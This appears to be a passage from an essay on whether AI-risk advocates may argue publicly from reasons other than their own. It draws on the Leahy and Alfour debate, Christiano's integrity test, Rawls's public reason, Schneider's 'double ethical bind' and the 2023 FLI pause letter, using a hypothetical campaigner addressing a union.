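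The discussion then turned to a 2023 Senate hearing, where Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know and that the question was really difficult, then recommended audits and oversight of where computing power goes. One commenter believed this understated Matheny's concern, while another thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. A person can be very worried and still have no idea of the odds, so the answer is poor evidence that Matheny hid anything. If the union chair asks Ruth the same question, she can avoid the ambiguity by saying she doesn't know how likely a loss of control is, but that it worries her more than anything else.

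### The price of speaking first

Leahy and Alfour also argue that people who keep quiet make it harder for everyone else to be candid. When they called for a halt to progress toward human-level AI, listeners often told them they were in the minority and that most people in AI safety accepted further development under Responsible Scaling Policies. These are companies' promises to add safeguards, or to pause, as their models become more dangerous. If many of those people privately wanted a halt, their silence made Leahy and Alfour look eccentric.

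For example, suppose ten advocates share a belief, and each would gain 10 units by stating it. Those who speak split a total penalty of 20 equally for sounding strange. Anyone who speaks alone ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, but if all ten speak, each loses only 2 and ends up with 8. They would all be better off if everyone spoke, but nobody wants to go first.

In this example, once two advocates have spoken, a third does better by joining them than by staying silent, ending up with 10 − 20 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, instead of nothing. Leahy and Alfour call the silent advocates defectors, which wrongly suggests that silence is the better choice whatever the others do. A joint statement would therefore help more than blame. Leahy and Alfour propose something similar, in which two prominent organizations announce their view in a press release, safety staff at AI companies repeat it, and company leaders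 who agree follow.

Other people's silence is also weaker evidence than the two of them assume, because some of those people may not hold the belief. One commenter put the chance of doom at 35%. He thought a presidential order in 2024 to pause scaling AI models would lower it to 25%, and a good regulatory agency would lower it to 5%. He said he hadn't considered these numbers carefully. Still, someone who believed them could campaign for the agency without hiding anything. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the post accuses of "the loudest silence," replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly.

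### Motives and friends in Washington

The post prompted a dialogue, *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and a policy worker who had once worked at Conjecture, Leahy's company. The policy worker used to share Leahy and Alfour's complaint but had become more sympathetic to people in government after moving to Washington. Existential risk takes a long time to explain, and connecting it to any particular bill takes several more steps. The policy worker was often tempted to mention it briefly and then talk about the nearest thing that was also true, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons.

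That technically satisfies the duty to volunteer one's reason. But the policy worker worried about what the dialogue calls a "missing mood." An advocate who says that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that the country must balance innovation with safety, doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. Officials may then add a line about catastrophe to a press release without taking the risk seriously.

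Habryka did not mind people skipping a long explanation. He often gives up on explaining things himself, and some of the contractors he hires believe that he runs a web startup. But he objected to people asking others to conceal their beliefs and connections. A few people in AI governance had asked the policy worker to play down their friendship if anyone wondered how they knew each other. An honest answer would then have looked like disloyalty. Ruth does something similar if she tells a new employee never to mention extinction at the branch, because the employee then has to keep her secret too.

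The two of them tried to work out when such privacy is acceptable. People may keep quiet about who they are dating because it is personal, but the policy workers were hiding their ties to effective altruism because disclosure would make them less effective. Habryka accepts active concealment by dissidents under a dictatorship, or by gay people in a hostile society. He thinks it is justified only if one seriously expects the listener to do something quite unreasonable, not merely because one has considered the listener's worry and found it mistaken. He also thought the public had good grounds to ask who was connected to whom after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism.

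The worst Ruth can expect is that the branch members will laugh at her and vote against her, which they are entitled to do. She would therefore have no excuse for active concealment by Habryka's standard. The policy worker's tentative rule was to be honest when asked and never to ask others to play anything down, but to feel free not to raise the subject. Under that rule, Ruth could give the layoffs speech as long as she and her staff answered questions truthfully.

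Habryka also doubted that Leahy and Alfour followed their own rule. He said Alfour had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that public criticism made diplomacy harder. The policy worker had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture. Even if Habryka is right, the two men's inconsistency would not weaken their argument.

### Acting as if everyone knew

Christiano had proposed a more exact test several years earlier. In *Integrity for Consequentialists*, he says he picks the action with the best consequences, but while considering each action, he pretends that choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

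Ruth would have to imagine that the branch secretary already knew, when he invited her, that she talks to unions about layoffs because the subject tests better than the danger she fears most, not just that he found out later. If he would have thought "they all do that, and her figures are good," she can give the speech. If he would have thrown her letter away, she has to count everything she hoped to gain from the evening as lost. In the trust-cost model, this means assuming that someone had exposed her before she started.

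Christiano argues that this standard applies even when the real chance of discovery is small, because people react more strongly to misconduct that they were unlikely to catch. Suppose that Alice would notice Bob's trick half the time and then trust him 2 units less, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If she would notice only 5% of the time but react ten times as strongly, the expected loss is still 0.05 × 20 = 1. He gives reasons to expect reactions to grow in this way, but no measurements. One critic replied that people trust those who follow ordinary conventions of honesty, and that reasoning about what should earn trust is a poor way to predict what actually earns it.

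The test doesn't rule out every lie. Christiano wrote that he would probably lie if someone asked him a question he didn't want to answer and declining would give the secret away. A reader suggested declining some harmless questions too, so that a refusal reveals nothing. This works for a person's health or salary, but hardly for Ruth, because a union learns something when a campaigner won't say why she is campaigning. About six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay, though with less conviction and more sympathy for moral norms that don't rest on consequences. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* gives a practical reason to go further in that direction, namely that people more readily trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect a reputation.

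Hoffman objects in *Taking integrity literally* that Christiano's test gives the audience too much power. Someone who hides a Jewish family from the Nazis would disappoint his Nazi neighbors if they knew what kind of person he was, but their disappointment should carry no moral weight. A milder form of the problem arises with the branch. If the members would rather visitors kept strange fears to themselves, Christiano's test permits Ruth to stay silent, and the members never learn what she thinks.

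Hoffman recommends choosing good habits over calculating each case. He says that when he wants to achieve something by speaking, he mostly thinks of ways to inform people of the reasons for it. If he instead practiced seeing people as objects with levers his words could pull, he would get better at manipulating them and worse at evaluating arguments. An advocate who spends her days comparing scores for messages has some reason to worry about this.

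### What political philosophers allow

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people may support a law in public with reasons that are not their own. Most of this work concerns religion, but it applies quite well to Ruth. The work starts from the idea of public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains as the requirement that moral or political principles be justifiable to everyone they are meant to apply to.

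In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), John Rawls describes what he calls conjecture, which is arguing from what you believe are another person's basic convictions. A secular citizen might show a believer that his faith gives him grounds for religious tolerance. Rawls insists that conjecture be "sincere and not manipulative." The speaker has to explain openly what she is doing and say that she doesn't hold the premises herself. Ruth does believe that jobs matter, so the parallel is loose, but she could be just as open by telling the branch, "Jobs aren't my main reason for wanting this license. I think they give you a good reason to want it."

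Strictly, Rawls places no such duty on her at the union hall. His requirements apply to judges, officials, candidates and the people who run their campaigns, but not to what he calls the background culture of churches, universities and other associations, which includes a union branch. When the senator votes to impose the license on companies, however, Rawls expects him to sincerely believe that the reasons he would give as an official are sufficient. He breaks that rule if he votes for the license because he fears extinction but tells the Senate only about layoffs, which he thinks could never justify it on their own.

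Rawls even rejects the demand that citizens always present what they consider the true grounds of their views. This doesn't help Ruth much, because he had in mind religious and philosophical doctrines that other citizens can't reasonably be expected to share. Her fear rests on claims about machines, which a welder or a senator can examine as well as she can. Rawls also says that justifying a law separately to each group doesn't give citizens a shared basis for it, and Ruth does something close to that in her week with the union, the senator and the student.

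Micah Schwartzman, a law professor, distinguishes the duty of sincerity, which is to believe what one says, from the duty of candor, which is also to disclose other things that bear on the matter. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) argues that candor may be desirable in a judge, but that judges who believe the justifications they give have done what legitimacy requires. Schwartzman later defended a sincerity requirement for public debate generally, and defended conjecture against the charge that it is insincere.

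On Schwartzman's view, Ruth may leave loss of control out of her speech. But she has to believe that jobs justify the license, not just that each of her figures is correct. If she thinks a retraining fund would protect the members better and cost less, she is being insincere even though every sentence in her speech is true.

The philosopher Robert Audi goes further and argues that citizens should not support a law that restricts people's freedom unless they have a secular reason that would be enough by itself to motivate their support. This is nearly the counterfactual test. Ruth satisfies Audi's rule because her fear is secular, but she would fail a similar rule that applied to the reasons she gives the branch.

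*Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, uses an example to show why people might care about motives even when the arguments are good. A man opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people, and without that dislike he would oppose it less or not at all. He can recite respectable arguments against it, but that doesn't mean he is reasoning with his fellow citizens in good faith. Ruth's hidden motive is to keep everyone alive, including the union members. They would probably forgive her for it, but they can't judge it unless they know about it.

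Convergence theorists such as Gerald Gaus are the most permissive. They hold that a law can be justified to people who share no reason for it, if each has a good enough reason of their own. The union members could support the license because of jobs, and the student because of loss of control. Gaus also wanted speakers to be sincere, so Ruth would need to believe that jobs give the members a good reason by their own standards. This requirement rules out the argument about the wells but allows most of what she tells the branch.

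*When Public Reason Fails Us* adds that arguing from other people's convictions can reassure them that the speaker means to treat them justly. The reassurance is credible because learning what someone else believes takes effort. Ruth can buy a ranking of 18 messages from a survey firm without meeting any union members, so her speech about layoffs is a much weaker signal of goodwill than the same speech from someone who spent a year talking to the branch.

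Convergence allows the members to support the license for their own reasons, but it gives Ruth no reason to hide hers. For that, she would have to turn to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who concludes in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this doctrine itself fairly secret. If Ruth's silence at the branch would help pass the license, and the license would help prevent extinction, Sidgwick's reasoning could justify the silence as long as nobody learned of it.

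Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism," after the residences of colonial governors, because it divides people into a few who know the real reasons and many whom they manage. Ruth could hardly keep a tested message secret anyway. She would also be judging whether her own case is an exception while badly wanting the members' votes. Unlike Sidgwick, Leahy and Alfour say that someone should be honest even if she believes it increases the chance of doom. They also expect honesty to reduce that chance in the long run, which makes their position easier to hold.

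### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists faced a similar choice in the 1980s. Stephen Schneider told Discover magazine in 1989 that scientists must tell the whole truth, including their doubts and caveats, but that as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He said this requires public support and media coverage, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest," adding, "I hope that means being both."

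Critics have often quoted the remark without that last sentence. In 1996 Schneider protested in the newsletter of the American Physical Society that the economist Julian Simon had misquoted him as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth." Simon had already told the editor that the quotation was wrong. Schneider explained that he had been complaining about short interviews, which leave no time for either the doubts or the full range of dangers. The complete quotation is evidence that he wasn't recommending exaggeration, though he did accept that a scientist on the air would leave out most of the doubts.

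His first remedy was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His second was to publish at every length, from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. Ruth could borrow the second by handing out a card with the address of an essay in which she ranks her reasons.

The card would help less than Schneider's books did. Someone who heard him on the radio and then read one of his books would find the same danger with more doubts, but a union member who read Ruth's essay would find a different danger. And if 5 members out of 100 looked up the essay, the other 95 would still believe that she came because of layoffs, so she still needs the fifteen seconds in the hall for them.

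### Signing for different reasons

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* stresses that the pause would have affected only the few companies able to train such models, not other research or existing products. News coverage focused on the danger to humanity's survival, but when Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signers, they found that few expected AI to wipe out humanity soon. More of them worried about how fast the companies were racing one another.

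A signer who cared mainly about that race did not have to hide it. The letter included questions about whether machines should flood people with propaganda, whether companies should automate away all the jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilization. Anyone could sign because of one of these questions and say so, as the interviewed signers did. A coalition like this is open because its members agree on a demand, the public can see that their reasons differ, and nobody asks them to pretend otherwise.

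Some readers still wrongly took each signature to mean that one more expert feared extinction. A signer who noticed this and didn't correct it because it helped the cause would be doing what Ruth does at the branch, but a signer who told the next reporter "I signed because of disinformation" would not. The one-sentence statement on extinction that followed in May left less room for misunderstanding, because nobody who rejected its claim could honestly sign it.

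Ruth and the branch could form an open coalition, with one leaflet explaining that the union wants the license because of layoffs and that Ruth's organization wants it because people could lose control of AI. Some members might refuse to work with her after reading it. If the employers later guaranteed everyone's jobs and the branch lost interest in the license, Ruth would be disappointed, but the branch would not have misled her.
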